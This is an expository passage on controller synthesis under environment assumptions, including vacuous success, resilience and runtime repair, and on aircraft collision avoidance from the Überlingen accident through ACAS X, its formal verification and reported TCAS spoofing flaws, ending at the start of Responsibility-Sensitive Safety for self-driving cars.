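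Synthesis from arbitrary LTL formulas can take doubly exponential time. A quantity that grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ is 256 for *n* = 3 and more than four billion for *n* = 5. Robot designers therefore often use a restricted form called *generalized reactivity of rank 1*, or GR(1). A GR(1) specification is an implication from assumptions about the environment to guarantees about the system. Each side may contain initial conditions, safety rules that relate one round to the next, and liveness conditions of the form GF *p*. For the door, it reads:

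GF *open* → ( G(*deliver* → *open*) and GF *deliver* )

Solving a GR(1) game takes time polynomial in the number of states, but each variable the engineer adds can double that number.

### Meeting the specification without doing the job

An implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. The robot therefore violates its specification only when the door keeps opening and the robot fails to do its job. If the door stops opening, the robot is correct whatever it does. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) criticizes this notion of correctness as very incomplete, and two of its objections matter most here.

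Once an assumption has failed, the specification no longer requires anything of the controller. Suppose the engineer assumes that a door stays open for one round after the robot goes through, so that it can come back out. One day a porter shuts it too early. The assumption was that this would never happen, so one early closing makes it permanently false. A controller that then stops working for good is as correct as one that waits for the next opening and carries on. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals. When too many planes arrive, the system may stop serving planes altogether and still meet its specification. They add that a synthesis program may use this freedom when it optimizes something else, such as the size of the circuit.

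The second objection is that the controller can make the assumption false itself. Suppose the door opens towards the robot, so it cannot open in the round after the robot has stood against it. If the robot stays there forever, the door stays shut and GF *open* is false. The robot has then met its specification without making a delivery, which is called *vacuous success*. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win a match provided that no player gets injured, and then injures one of the players near the end.

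GR(1) synthesis normally uses a stricter reading of the implication, which prevents some of these tricks. The system must keep its safety guarantees at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption. But the parked robot never drives into a closed door, so it breaks no safety guarantee. It only fails to deliver, and that failure does not become final in any round. Bloem and colleagues show the same problem with a system that never grants the requests it receives. The problem also occurs outside contrived examples. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* reports that tools such as slugs, a widely available GR(1) synthesizer, regularly produce controllers that violate their own assumptions.

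### Assumptions that the environment can keep

*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* deals with the parked robot by restricting what counts as an assumption. It defines an *environment assumption* as the non-empty set of environment strategies that the agent considers possible. If the engineer writes the assumption as a formula ω, the set contains every environment strategy that makes ω true whatever the agent does. If there is no such strategy, ω does not qualify as an assumption.

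GF *open* fails this test when the door swings towards the robot, because no porter can open a door that the robot blocks forever. The engineer could instead assume GF(*open* or *block*), where *block* is true when the robot stands against the door. A porter can always satisfy this assumption by opening the door whenever the robot isn't blocking it. A robot that parks against the door now satisfies the assumption without making the deliveries, so it violates the specification.

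To test a formula ω, the engineer swaps the roles in the game and checks whether the environment can force ω to hold. For LTL, this is as hard as synthesis. Bloem and colleagues call the same test *assumption compatibility* and offer it as a guideline for designers, though they consider it a rather strong requirement. Even the natural assumption that a door keeps opening fails the test if the robot can block the door.

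Once ω has passed the test, an agent strategy solves the problem if it achieves the goal γ against every environment strategy in the set. This is different from realizing the implication ω → γ, as the paper shows with a counterexample. The environment controls *y* (the door opens), the agent controls *x* (the robot enters), and only the first round matters. The assumption ω is *y* → *x* (if the door opens, the robot enters), and the goal γ is *y* → not *x* (if the door opens, the robot stays outside).

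The environment moves first. If it opens the door, the robot can stay outside and make ω false. The environment can therefore guarantee ω only by keeping the door shut, so every strategy in the set does this. With the door shut, γ holds whatever the robot does, so every robot strategy is a solution, including "always enter". But "always enter" does not realize the implication, because if the door opens and the robot enters, ω is true and γ is false.

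The two definitions test the robot against different environments. The implication tests "always enter" against every environment that satisfies ω when paired with that particular robot, including one that opens the door. The 2018 definition excludes this environment because it would violate ω if paired with a robot that stayed outside. The paper calls the implication too pessimistic because including such an environment treats it as if it knew the agent's strategy, which it does not know in the paper's setting.

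Synthesis programs can still use the implication to find solutions. The paper proves that if ω is an environment assumption, a solution exists exactly when some strategy realizes ω → γ. A strategy that realizes the implication achieves γ whenever ω holds, and ω always holds against the environments in the set. Conversely, if no strategy realizes the implication, the environment has a strategy that makes ω true and γ false against every agent. This follows from a theorem Martin proved in 1975, which shows that one side always has a winning strategy in games of this kind. The environment's strategy is in the set, so no solution exists. In the door example, the strategy "stay outside if the door opens" realizes the implication.

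The implication is also the safer choice if the porter may be adversarial. A porter who has seen that a robot always enters can open the door, knowing that ω will hold and the robot will miss its goal. This does not work against a robot that realizes the implication. The theorem also means that requiring the implication never makes a solvable problem unsolvable.

An engineer can also restrict the controller instead of the assumption. Bloem and colleagues review a method with two kinds of controller. An *assumption-preserving* controller never prevents the environment from satisfying the assumptions. A *best-effort* controller may do so only if no other controller that meets the guarantees could have avoided it. Best-effort controllers are unrelated to the best-effort plans of the previous section. For example, if the robot can unload only in the door's path, a best-effort controller may briefly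 stop the door from opening while the robot unloads, but an assumption-preserving controller may not.

These remedies all concern violations that the controller itself causes. If the porter breaks the assumption for reasons of his own, the robot is still not required to do anything. An adversary can exploit this simply by holding the door shut.

### Tolerating occasional violations

When an assumption is violated, a controller is most useful if it keeps meeting its guarantees. The designer can try to ensure this by deleting the assumption before synthesis, but Bloem and colleagues point out that this rarely works, because engineers usually add assumptions only when they need them. Even so, the controller may not need such an assumption in every round.

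One way to use this is *k-resilience*. A *k*-resilient controller meets its guarantees as long as no more than *k* violations of the safety assumptions occur between violation-free periods long enough for it to recover. Bloem and colleagues describe a synthesis method that also identifies which assumptions can be violated without voiding the guarantees. If tolerating violations of one assumption means giving up tolerance for another, the method gives the designer all the best combinations. If the porter shut the robot in once, a 1-resilient controller might cope by having it wait inside until the door next opened. The guarantees would not apply if the porter shut the robot in again before it had recovered.

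Designers usually choose *k* with accidental faults in mind. Suppose a faulty door closer shuts too early in 1% of rounds, at random, and the robot needs ten rounds to recover. The chance of a second fault during the recovery is about 10%, but an adversary who knows the controller can cause one every time. *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games* (Neider, Totzke and Zimmermann) studies a related measure and describes the disturbances it covers as "non-antagonistic". Against an adversary, *k*-resilience is still a guarantee only if something limits how often the adversary can act, such as a lock that takes a minute to reset. A low fault rate in last year's log does not provide that limit.

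*Recovery transitions* are less demanding. They are extra instructions for returning the controller to normal operation after an assumption fails, when that is still possible. *Correct High-level Robot Behavior in Environments with Unexpected Events* (Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit, 2014) builds them into robot controllers so that the robot makes progress towards its goals "whenever possible". Unlike a *k*-resilient controller, a controller with recovery transitions does not consider future violations when choosing its normal behaviour. The robot might therefore enter a room where it could not recover from a violation, even if it had a safer route.

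*Robust synthesis* lets the controller sometimes break its guarantees but limits how badly. A designer can give each error a weight and require that the system's errors total at most, for example, twice the environment's. If all errors weigh the same, five by the porter could then excuse up to ten by the robot. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) presents a tool that ensures the weaker property that finitely many violations of the safety assumptions lead to only finitely many violations of the safety guarantees. Any violation could be the last, so the controller has to try to recover after each one. But the property doesn't limit the controller's violations if an adversary never stops violating the assumptions, and an adversary who stops after a thousand violations may already have done all the damage it wanted.

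The assumption GF *open* is harder to handle because it is a liveness assumption. Even if the door has been shut for an hour, it may open in the next minute, so no observation can prove that the assumption has failed, and a count of errors cannot include such a failure. *Synthesizing robust systems* (2014) proposes that if liveness assumptions fail, the controller should still meet as many guarantees as possible. For example, a robot that also serves a ward without a door should keep delivering there while the laboratory is closed.

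### Monitoring and repair

Wong and colleagues also update the assumptions while the robot is working. They start from a set of candidate assumptions and revise it whenever an observation contradicts one. If the revised specification is unrealizable, a person has to supply a further assumption, such as that an obstacle in an aisle will keep moving out of the way. With that assumption, the robot waits for the obstacle to move.

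Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024), in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, give the robot new skills instead of involving a person. A run-time monitor checks every safety assumption against the state before each step, the skill in use and the state afterwards. If an assumption has failed, the robot stops the skill. The program then rewrites the assumption to also allow the transition just observed, and tries to synthesize a new controller from the current state. If this fails, it creates new skills by randomly changing the start and end conditions of old ones until the task becomes realizable. A motion planner then works out the physical movements.

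Meng and Kress-Gazit demonstrated this with a Stretch, a mobile robot with one arm, in a room laid out like a small factory. The robot had to take a cup to a loading table whenever it was empty and to an assembly table whenever it was full. The original specification assumed that a stone and a cone would stay where they were, and that the cup would change between full and empty only at the right table. All of these assumptions failed during one run.

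| What happened | What the robot did | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| The stone appeared on the table where the robot was going to put a block | Put the block where the stone had been | 17.5 seconds |
| The cup became empty while the robot was carrying it to assembly | Turned back to the loading table | 12.5 seconds |
| The cone moved into a passage that both of the robot's routes used | Used new routes around it | 98.1 seconds |

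The search for new skills took most of the time in each case. The search is random, so it does not always find the simplest answer. The robot turned back with two new movements where one would have been enough, but in another run, finding the single movement took 38 seconds instead of 10.7. The demonstration shows that the method can work on a real robot, but one run with three staged violations does not establish a success rate.

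The robot has no guarantee during a repair, but after a successful one it has a full guarantee again under the relaxed assumption. Repair cannot help if the obstacle enters the area where the robot already is, because the robot has then already broken the rule that the two must stay apart. It also cannot help if the robot's motors or position estimates are too unreliable to carry out the new skill.

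An adversary could exploit how narrowly the program relaxes its assumptions about obstacles. The new assumption allows the cone to make the move that the robot saw, but only when every other object is in the same place and the robot is using the same skill. The same move with the cup on a different table is a new violation. Each new violation interrupts the robot and requires at least one more synthesis, so a person could interrupt it repeatedly by moving the cone. They could also push the cone into the robot's path at the last moment and cause a violation from which the robot cannot recover.

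It would be even easier for the porter to keep the door shut, because the monitor checks only safety assumptions and would never react. The engineer could replace GF *open* with an assumption that the door is never shut for more than ten minutes in a row. A monitor can check this, and the robot can look for another route after ten minutes. But an honest porter on a lunch break would also violate the assumption, and a hostile porter could satisfy it by opening the door for a moment every nine minutes when the robot was elsewhere.

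### Degraded specifications

Georgescu and colleagues change the specification after a violation and ask which possible change is best. Their first example is an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two devices may use a shared connection. It must eventually grant every request, never grant both devices access at once, and grant nothing while it is switched off. The specification assumes that the arbiter is never switched off, and then somebody switches it off. An earlier repair method deleted both the assumption and the rule against granting access while off. Georgescu and colleagues keep the rule and weaken the assumption from "always on" to "on again and again", which makes all the original guarantees realizable.

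The method starts with the assumptions that the observed events violated. It can weaken each one by narrowing when it applies, by allowing another outcome, or by replacing "now" with "eventually". If the resulting specification is unrealizable, the method works out how the environment could defeat the specification and weakens the guarantees until they permit those events. It repeats this until it has a set of realizable specifications, then discards any that are worse than another in the set.

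A specification is better if its guarantees are stronger. If two have the same guarantees, Georgescu and colleagues prefer the one with stronger assumptions, because a single observation is weak evidence about what else may happen. A controller that assumes less works in more situations, but a program that weakens the assumptions too much may allow for behaviour nobody has seen, and the next real surprise may then force it to give up a guarantee it could have kept. If two specifications preserve different guarantees and neither set is stronger, the program leaves the choice to a person.

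The mine pump, a standard test problem, shows why that choice can matter. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, a method that can only delete formulas has to drop one of the two rules. Dropping the methane rule produces a pump that always runs, and dropping the water rule produces one that never runs. A finer change keeps the methane rule and requires the pump to run when the water is high and there is no methane.

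Georgescu and colleagues compared their method with deletion on five problems: the arbiter, the mine pump, a lift and two versions of a traffic system. In all five, their method found a better specification, judged by criteria they had set themselves. In the lift and one of the traffic problems, deletion kept all the guarantees too, so the only gain was a more precise assumption. The tests compared formulas rather than the performance of working controllers.

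The results list the mine pump among the cases that keep all the original guarantees, but according to the discussion, some of its preferred specifications need weaker ones. No controller can keep both original rules when water and methane are both high, because the pump would have to be on and off at once. So either the guarantees are weaker than listed, or the new assumptions still fail in the situation that prompted the change, which would make the success vacuous.

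The search is also slow. For the mine pump, the program examined 4,571 specifications to find one. Georgescu and colleagues therefore say that engineers can use the method only in advance, by guessing which failures may occur and preparing a specification for each. If an assumption is violated in a way nobody prepared for, the old controller keeps running, but its guarantees no longer apply.

The new controller has a guarantee again once it is running, but the guarantee may be less useful than before, even if its wording is the same. When the arbiter was always on, it could grant a request promptly. If it is only on again and again, it still grants every request eventually, but the wait has no limit. Similarly, if a hospital replaces the assumption "the laboratory door is always open" with "the door opens again and again", it can keep the guarantee GF *deliver* word for word, but samples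 may spoil while they wait outside the door.

An adversary could deliberately trigger the change to the weaker specification. In the mine, anyone who can make the methane sensor read high can keep the pump off while the water rises, and the finer rule permits this. The original rule did not permit it, although its guarantee would have lapsed at the same moment. The method cannot reverse the change, because it only weakens assumptions and never strengthens guarantees. An adversary who stages one violation may therefore deprive the owner of a guarantee permanently, unless a person later decides that the event was an attack and restores the old specification.

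## Aircraft collision avoidance when the other aircraft may not cooperate

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried a working Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots about nearby aircraft and advises them to climb or descend if a collision threatens. The systems advised the Boeing's crew to descend and the Tupolev's crew to climb. The Boeing's crew complied, but the Tupolev's crew followed an air traffic controller who had told them to descend.

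Like the robot controllers in the previous section, TCAS depends on an assumption about how others will behave, in this case that the other aircraft's crew will follow the advice from their own device.

### The last minute over Überlingen

TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It uses the replies to estimate, every second, the time until the closest approach. At cruising height, it issues a *traffic advisory*, which is only a warning, when 48 seconds remain. When 35 seconds remain, it issues a *resolution advisory*, which tells the crew how to change their vertical speed. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two devices exchange messages so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The usual resolution advisory calls for a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute, and pilots should start to respond within five seconds.

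An aircraft climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute moves 25 feet vertically each second. If one aircraft climbs and the other descends at that rate, they gain 1,250 feet of separation in 25 seconds. If both descend at that rate, their vertical separation does not change.

The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the sequence from flight recorders, radar and radio recordings.

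| Seconds before the collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | | Controller tells the crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend"; the crew starts to descend | TCAS: "climb"; the crew starts to descend |
| 29 | | Controller repeats the instruction |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent"; the crew descends faster | |
| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb"; the crew keeps descending |

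TCAS advised the Boeing to descend because it was flying about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was advising them to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls briefly pulled back, and the descent stopped getting steeper. After the controller repeated his instruction to descend, the pilot pushed forward again.

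The controller did not know about the TCAS advice because the system did not send it to the ground. He was working alone, with two screens and two radio frequencies, and he missed the Boeing crew's report of their descent while another aircraft was calling him. He had also noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft the prescribed distance apart. But the BFU concluded that his instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Simulations by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the TCAS advice would also have prevented it if both crews had followed it. The aircraft collided because the Boeing crew followed TCAS while the other crew followed the controller, so both descended.

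The Boeing crew then followed the advice to descend faster, which made matters worse by reducing the altitude difference between the aircraft. That advice was safe only if the Tupolev did not descend, a possibility that a worst-case planner would have allowed for.

The Tupolev's crew were not adversarial, and they had reasons to follow the controller over TCAS. Their flight manual described correctly following controllers' instructions as one of the most important tools for avoiding collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument. The international rules told pilots to use their best judgement. A similar conflict had nearly caused a far larger disaster in Japan the year before. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports that the crew of a Boeing 747 initially followed the controller instead of TCAS, and missed a DC-10 by a few metres after a sudden evasive manoeuvre. The two aircraft were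 carrying 677 people.

### New rules for pilots and a correction to the software

Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever a controller tells them, unless it is too dangerous to comply. International procedures now give TCAS this priority and forbid controllers from redirecting an aircraft whose crew has reported a TCAS manoeuvre. The rule for controllers works only if they hear the report, so the BFU also recommended sending resolution advisories to them automatically.

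In 2004, the BFU added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an advisory. This rule matters even for crews who decide not to follow the advisory. If the Tupolev had stayed level while the Boeing descended at 1,500 feet a minute for 25 seconds, the aircraft would still have gained 625 feet of vertical separation.

Rules make a violation of the assumption less likely, but the software must still handle one when it occurs. Both aircraft carried TCAS version 7.0, which could reverse its advice during an encounter, but only if at least nine seconds had passed since the first advisory and at least four remained before the predicted collision. The predicted separation also had to be greater in the new direction than in the old one, and the aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The designers added these conditions to prevent frequent reversals,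 which would have made pilots lose trust in TCAS.

Two aircraft that descend together can stay within 100 feet of each other until they collide. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) lists this flaw as a contributory factor in both the Überlingen accident and the Japanese incident. Engineers had developed a correction before Überlingen. In EUROCONTROL's simulation of the accident, the corrected software reversed its advice early enough to separate the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had obeyed. The next version of TCAS, 7.1, corrects the flaw. According to EUROCONTROL's *Version 7.1 is coming…* (2012), European law required it on new aircraft from March 2012 and on existing ones by December 2015, more than 13 years after the accident.

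Reversing the advice is also risky because the other crew's next move is uncertain. The Tupolev's pilot pulled back on the controls six seconds after the advice to climb. A system that reversed its advice immediately would have told him to descend just as he seemed to be starting to comply.

### Coordinated, disobedient and unequipped intruders

Aviation engineers call the other aircraft the *intruder*, even if it has done nothing wrong. Suppose the planner's own aircraft starts level with the intruder and descends at 1,500 feet a minute. The table leaves out the time pilots need to react and change speed, except in the last row, where the planner's own aircraft starts to climb only after 15 seconds.

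| Intruder | What the intruder does | Separation after 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated | Follows its own advice to climb | 1,250 feet |
| Unequipped | Stays level | 625 feet |
| Equipped but disobedient | Descends at the same rate | 0 feet |
| Equipped but disobedient, with a reversal | Descends while the planner's aircraft goes from descending to climbing | 500 feet |

An unequipped intruder may also descend, because its crew may be following a controller or avoiding what they see through the window. Unlike a disobedient intruder, though, it has not sent the planner a message that its crew has been told to climb. That message is misleading when the crew disobeys, even though the device that sent it is working correctly. An intruder without a working transponder is worse still, because TCAS cannot detect it.

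*Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) deals with airspace in which intruders carry different equipment. For a coordinated intruder, the planner can restrict itself to advice compatible with the intruder's. It can also monitor any intruder's actual vertical speed, which shows within a few seconds whether the crew is doing what the message implied.

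### How ACAS X computes its advice

People wrote the rules of TCAS by hand, including thresholds such as the 100 feet required for a reversal. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, describe this logic as difficult to modify, and it does not easily support new sources of information about other aircraft. A report to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) by Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, took a different approach, in which engineers describe the problem and a computer works out the best advice. The FAA developed TCAS's successor, ACAS X, along these lines.

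The description is a *Markov decision process*, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action taken. In the core of ACAS X, five quantities define the state:

- the difference in altitude between the two aircraft
- the vertical speed of the planner's aircraft
- the vertical speed of the intruder
- the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally
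- the advisory now in force

The actions are the possible advisories, which include giving no advice, telling the crew not to climb or not to descend, and telling them to climb or descend at a given rate. The system can later strengthen, weaken or reverse its advice.

The model has to predict what both aircraft will do. It assumes that the planner's own pilot will follow an advisory after some delay, and that the intruder's vertical speed will change at random by a small amount each second. If that change were typically 3 feet per second, the intruder's altitude would be uncertain by about 55 feet after 10 seconds and 285 feet after 30. An early prediction of a collision is therefore often wrong, and a system that reacted to every one would constantly interrupt pilots unnecessarily.

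The engineers balance the two kinds of error by assigning costs. A collision has a very high cost, and each alert, strengthening or reversal has a small one. The best policy has the lowest expected total cost. The method for finding it, *dynamic programming*, works backwards from the moment when the aircraft overlap horizontally. At that moment, the cost is that of a collision if they are too close in altitude, and zero otherwise. For each earlier second, the computer applies the formula

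J*ₜ*(*s*) = min*ₐ* [ C(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) J*ₜ*₋₁(*s*′) ]

Here J*ₜ*(*s*) is the lowest expected cost from state *s* with *t* seconds left, C(*s*, *a*) is the immediate cost of advisory *a*, and P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the next state is *s*′. The sum is over all possible next states. The computer has already calculated the costs for *t* − 1 seconds, so it only has to compare the advisories one second at a time.

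To apply the formula to a simplified case, suppose an intruder is climbing towards the planner's altitude and may level off below it. An alert carries a penalty of 1 and a collision a penalty of 100. Alerting now would leave a 0.1% chance of collision, for an expected penalty of 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. If the planner waits and the intruder levels off, the penalty is zero. If the intruder keeps climbing, a late alert leaves a 2% chance of collision, for an expected penalty of 1 + 2 = 3. When the intruder has a 90% chance of levelling off, the expected penalty for waiting is only 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so the planner waits. It would alert immediately if that chance were below about 63%.

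ACAS X carries a table of costs computed long before the flight. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, point out that imperfect sensors leave the positions and speeds of both aircraft uncertain. In flight, the system therefore assigns a probability to each possible state of the two aircraft. It looks up the cost of each advisory in those states, interpolating between table entries, and picks the advisory with the lowest average cost, weighted by probability. It repeats the process with each new set of measurements. This approximation treats the uncertainty as if it would disappear after the next step, so the system never chooses an advisory to learn more about the intruder.

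ACAS X has an advantage over hand-written rules when an intruder disobeys the advice from its own collision avoidance system. The ACAS X table distinguishes descending intruders from climbing ones by their vertical speed, and the system reverses its advice when the expected benefit outweighs the penalty for reversing. It doesn't need a separate rule that anticipates why the crew disobeyed. According to FlightGlobal, Wes Olson of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which helped to develop ACAS X, told a US hearing in 2025 that the system could better handle unexpected manoeuvres.

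The random model, like the hospital robot's fixed 10% chance of a blocked corridor, does not represent an agent that deliberately reacts to the planner. In the simplified case, an adversary who always kept climbing would raise the chance of collision from 0.1% to 2%, because the planner would wait for it to level off. Frequent updates limit this increase because the planner can still issue the late alert. But an adversary with a faster aircraft could match every climb and descent, and no table of vertical advice would help.

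### What proof adds to simulation

Mid-air collisions are too rare to test a system by waiting for them. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) puts the rate for jet transport aircraft at about one in 100 million flight hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a new system does no worse than this would take some 300 million flight hours without a collision. Developers therefore rely on simulation. *ACAS X*, from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, reports billions of hours of virtual test flights.

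Simulation estimates how often the system fails in encounters like those in the test set. It can test late reactions, crews who don't follow the advice, and faulty sensors, if the simulation includes them. But it only samples the possible states, so it can miss a small group where the advice is bad. The core table of ACAS X divides its five-dimensional state space into 29,212,664 regions, and *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) estimates that checking the table directly would involve at least half a trillion cases.

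Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues found a way round this in 2015. They left aside the question of how ACAS X picks its advice and worked out when a given piece of advice is safe. For each advisory, they defined a *safe region*, the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it will avoid a collision. They then used a computer program to prove this for aircraft that move continuously, without dividing space or time into steps. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates the basic theorem as

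(*init* ∧ *L*) → [ ((*advisory*; ?*L* ∪ *skip*); *acc*; *motion*)\* ] *nocol*

The left side requires the aircraft to start in the safe region *L* of the current advisory and some simple initial conditions to hold. The part in brackets describes the encounter as a loop. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory, which must pass the test ?*L*, or keeps the old one. The pilot then chooses an acceleration that complies with the advisory, and the aircraft move. The star allows any number of rounds, and the square brackets mean that the conclusion, no collision, holds after every possible run.

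Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude and the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet a minute. To be safe, the planner's aircraft must be at least 100 feet above the intruder by the time they overlap horizontally. Climbing that far takes about 5.6 seconds if the pilot responds at once with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, and 10.6 seconds if the pilot needs five seconds to react. Advice given eight seconds before the overlap is therefore safe only if the pilot reacts quickly enough. Jeannin and colleagues proved separate theorems for immediate and delayed reactions. They also considered advice that is safe only for a limited time but still allows a second advisory that will keep the aircraft apart.

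The example also depends on the intruder staying level. If it started to climb at the same rate, no amount of warning would make the advice safe. The 2015 proofs assumed that the intruder would keep a constant velocity. This covers a Tupolev that is level or already descending steadily, but not one whose pilot pushes the nose down after the advice arrives.

Jeannin and colleagues needed safe regions that a computer could check quickly so that they could compare the theorems with the real system. Their first definition of a region was implicit and referred to the positions of the aircraft at all future times. They also derived an explicit version, whose formulas contain only the current positions and speeds and the limits on the pilot's response. They could then take a state from the ACAS X table, look up its advisory and test whether the state lay in that advisory's safe region.

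The comparison found counterexamples, states in which an early version of ACAS X gave advice that the theorem did not certify as safe. A counterexample may not be a design error, since the aircraft may already be too close for any advice to work, or the table may rely on a later correction. It is more serious if another advisory would have been safe in the same state. The number of counterexamples is a poor measure of risk because the check counts states that aircraft almost never reach as heavily as common ones. To learn how much a counterexample matters, engineers have to go back to simulation to estimate how often aircraft reach that state.

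*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* removes the assumption that the intruder flies predictably. It treats the encounter as a game in which the two pilots make independent decisions, and it identifies conditions under which the planner's aircraft always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision. This resembles the strong plans discussed earlier. Some limit on the intruder is still necessary, because an intruder that can copy every manoeuvre can always force a collision. A proof of this kind shows only that a safe manoeuvre exists, not that the ACAS X table will recommend it or that the crew will fly it.

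### False signals

All these calculations use positions that other aircraft report or that TCAS works out from their replies. In 2024, researchers from Italy and Switzerland showed that false radio signals can corrupt this information. The University of Genoa's *Serious vulnerabilities discovered in the anti-collision system of airliners* reports that the team triggered false collision alerts in certified equipment of the kind airliners carry, and disabled a critical function of TCAS.

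*Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, a January 2025 notice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes two vulnerabilities in TCAS versions up to 7.1. One can make nonexistent aircraft appear on the display and may trigger unwanted resolution advisories. The other can switch off resolution advisories on aircraft with older transponders. CISA judges that both work in a laboratory but need very specific conditions, and that attackers are unlikely to exploit them elsewhere. It had received no reports of public exploitation.

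After consulting the FAA and the researchers, CISA concluded that upgrading to ACAS X or a newer transponder fully fixes the flaw that disables advisories. It listed no available remedy for false aircraft, and the notice's update history shows no revision since its first publication. A better decision table does not solve the problem of false aircraft. If a false intruder flies like an ordinary aircraft, ACAS X can apply its table correctly and still advise the pilot to avoid an aircraft that does not exist. The safety theorems do not help either, because they concern the aircraft's true positions.

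Because pilots must follow TCAS, a convincing false advisory is also more powerful. The crew cannot stop to check with the controller, because in a real encounter the delay could be fatal. Following the false advice for 25 seconds at 1,500 feet a minute would take the aircraft 625 feet from its assigned altitude, more than half of the 1,000 feet that normally separates cruising levels. Given CISA's assessment, pilots would still be wrong to distrust real advisories because of this risk. At Überlingen, two aircraft collided after one crew did not follow its advisory.

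### Where ACAS X stood in 2026

ACAS X is a family of systems that includes ACAS Xa for airliners and Xo, which adds special modes for operations such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. Xu is for large unmanned aircraft, sXu is for small ones, and Xr is for helicopters and urban air taxis. FlightGlobal reported that by early 2026, US and European regulators had acted to permit ACAS X in commercial airspace.

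In Europe, Xa is an optional replacement for TCAS. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011), as later amended, requires either TCAS version 7.1 or ACAS Xa on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms at take-off or may carry more than 19 passengers. According to the recitals of the amending regulation, on EUR-Lex, Xa was already an accepted alternative under international standards. Aircraft with ACAS X will therefore continue to meet intruders that use the older logic for years.

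Pressure for faster adoption in the United States followed the collision of an airliner and an army helicopter over the Potomac River in Washington on 29 January 2025, which killed 67 people. The airliner's TCAS worked as designed, but it does not issue resolution advisories close to the ground. An FAA official told investigators that ACAS Xa, with its present limits, would not have issued one either. In a simulation of the accident, a prototype of Xr on the helicopter gave its crew a traffic advisory 73 seconds before the collision.

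US lawmakers have focused on ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. UA.News' *US lawmakers agree on ADS-B In requirement* (2026) reports that they agreed in principle on 17 November 2026 to require it in much of the country's controlled airspace. The Senate's version of the bill sets a deadline of 31 December 2031. Investigators estimated that an alert system based on ADS-B could have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the Potomac collision. Congress had not yet passed the bill, and CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* reports that negotiators still had details to settle with the House Armed Services Committee. An earlier version had failed in the House by one vote after the Pentagon objected to its requirements for military aircraft.

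## Driving rules that assume other road users behave reasonably

Two airliners on a collision course can exchange messages and give their crews coordinated advice. Most cars cannot, so a self-driving car has to choose its distance from other vehicles while knowing little about their brakes or their drivers' attention and intentions. No plan can keep it safe from everything those drivers might do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the example of a car on a highway with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides. If the others close in, the car cannot prevent a collision, and it could rule out this situation only by staying off the road.

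The three researchers, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) instead. RSS is a set of formulas for what a driver may reasonably assume about other road users and what the driver owes them. It draws on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also wanted an alternative to proving safety by mileage, which is as impractical for cars as for aircraft. Human drivers have roughly one fatal accident per million hours, and they expect society to demand a thousandfold improvement. Demonstrating that would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after every change to the planning software. Simulation doesn't solve this, because a new driving style may confuse human drivers in ways the simulator doesn't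 model.

### A safe following distance

RSS starts from five rules that most drivers would recognise:

- Don't run into the car ahead.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on your right of way when somebody fails to yield.
- Take care where you can't see far.
- Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

The rule about the car ahead becomes a minimum distance. Suppose the leader suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The follower needs some time to respond, and in the worst case it is accelerating during that time. It then brakes until it stops. The distance is safe if the follower stops behind the leader:

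*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

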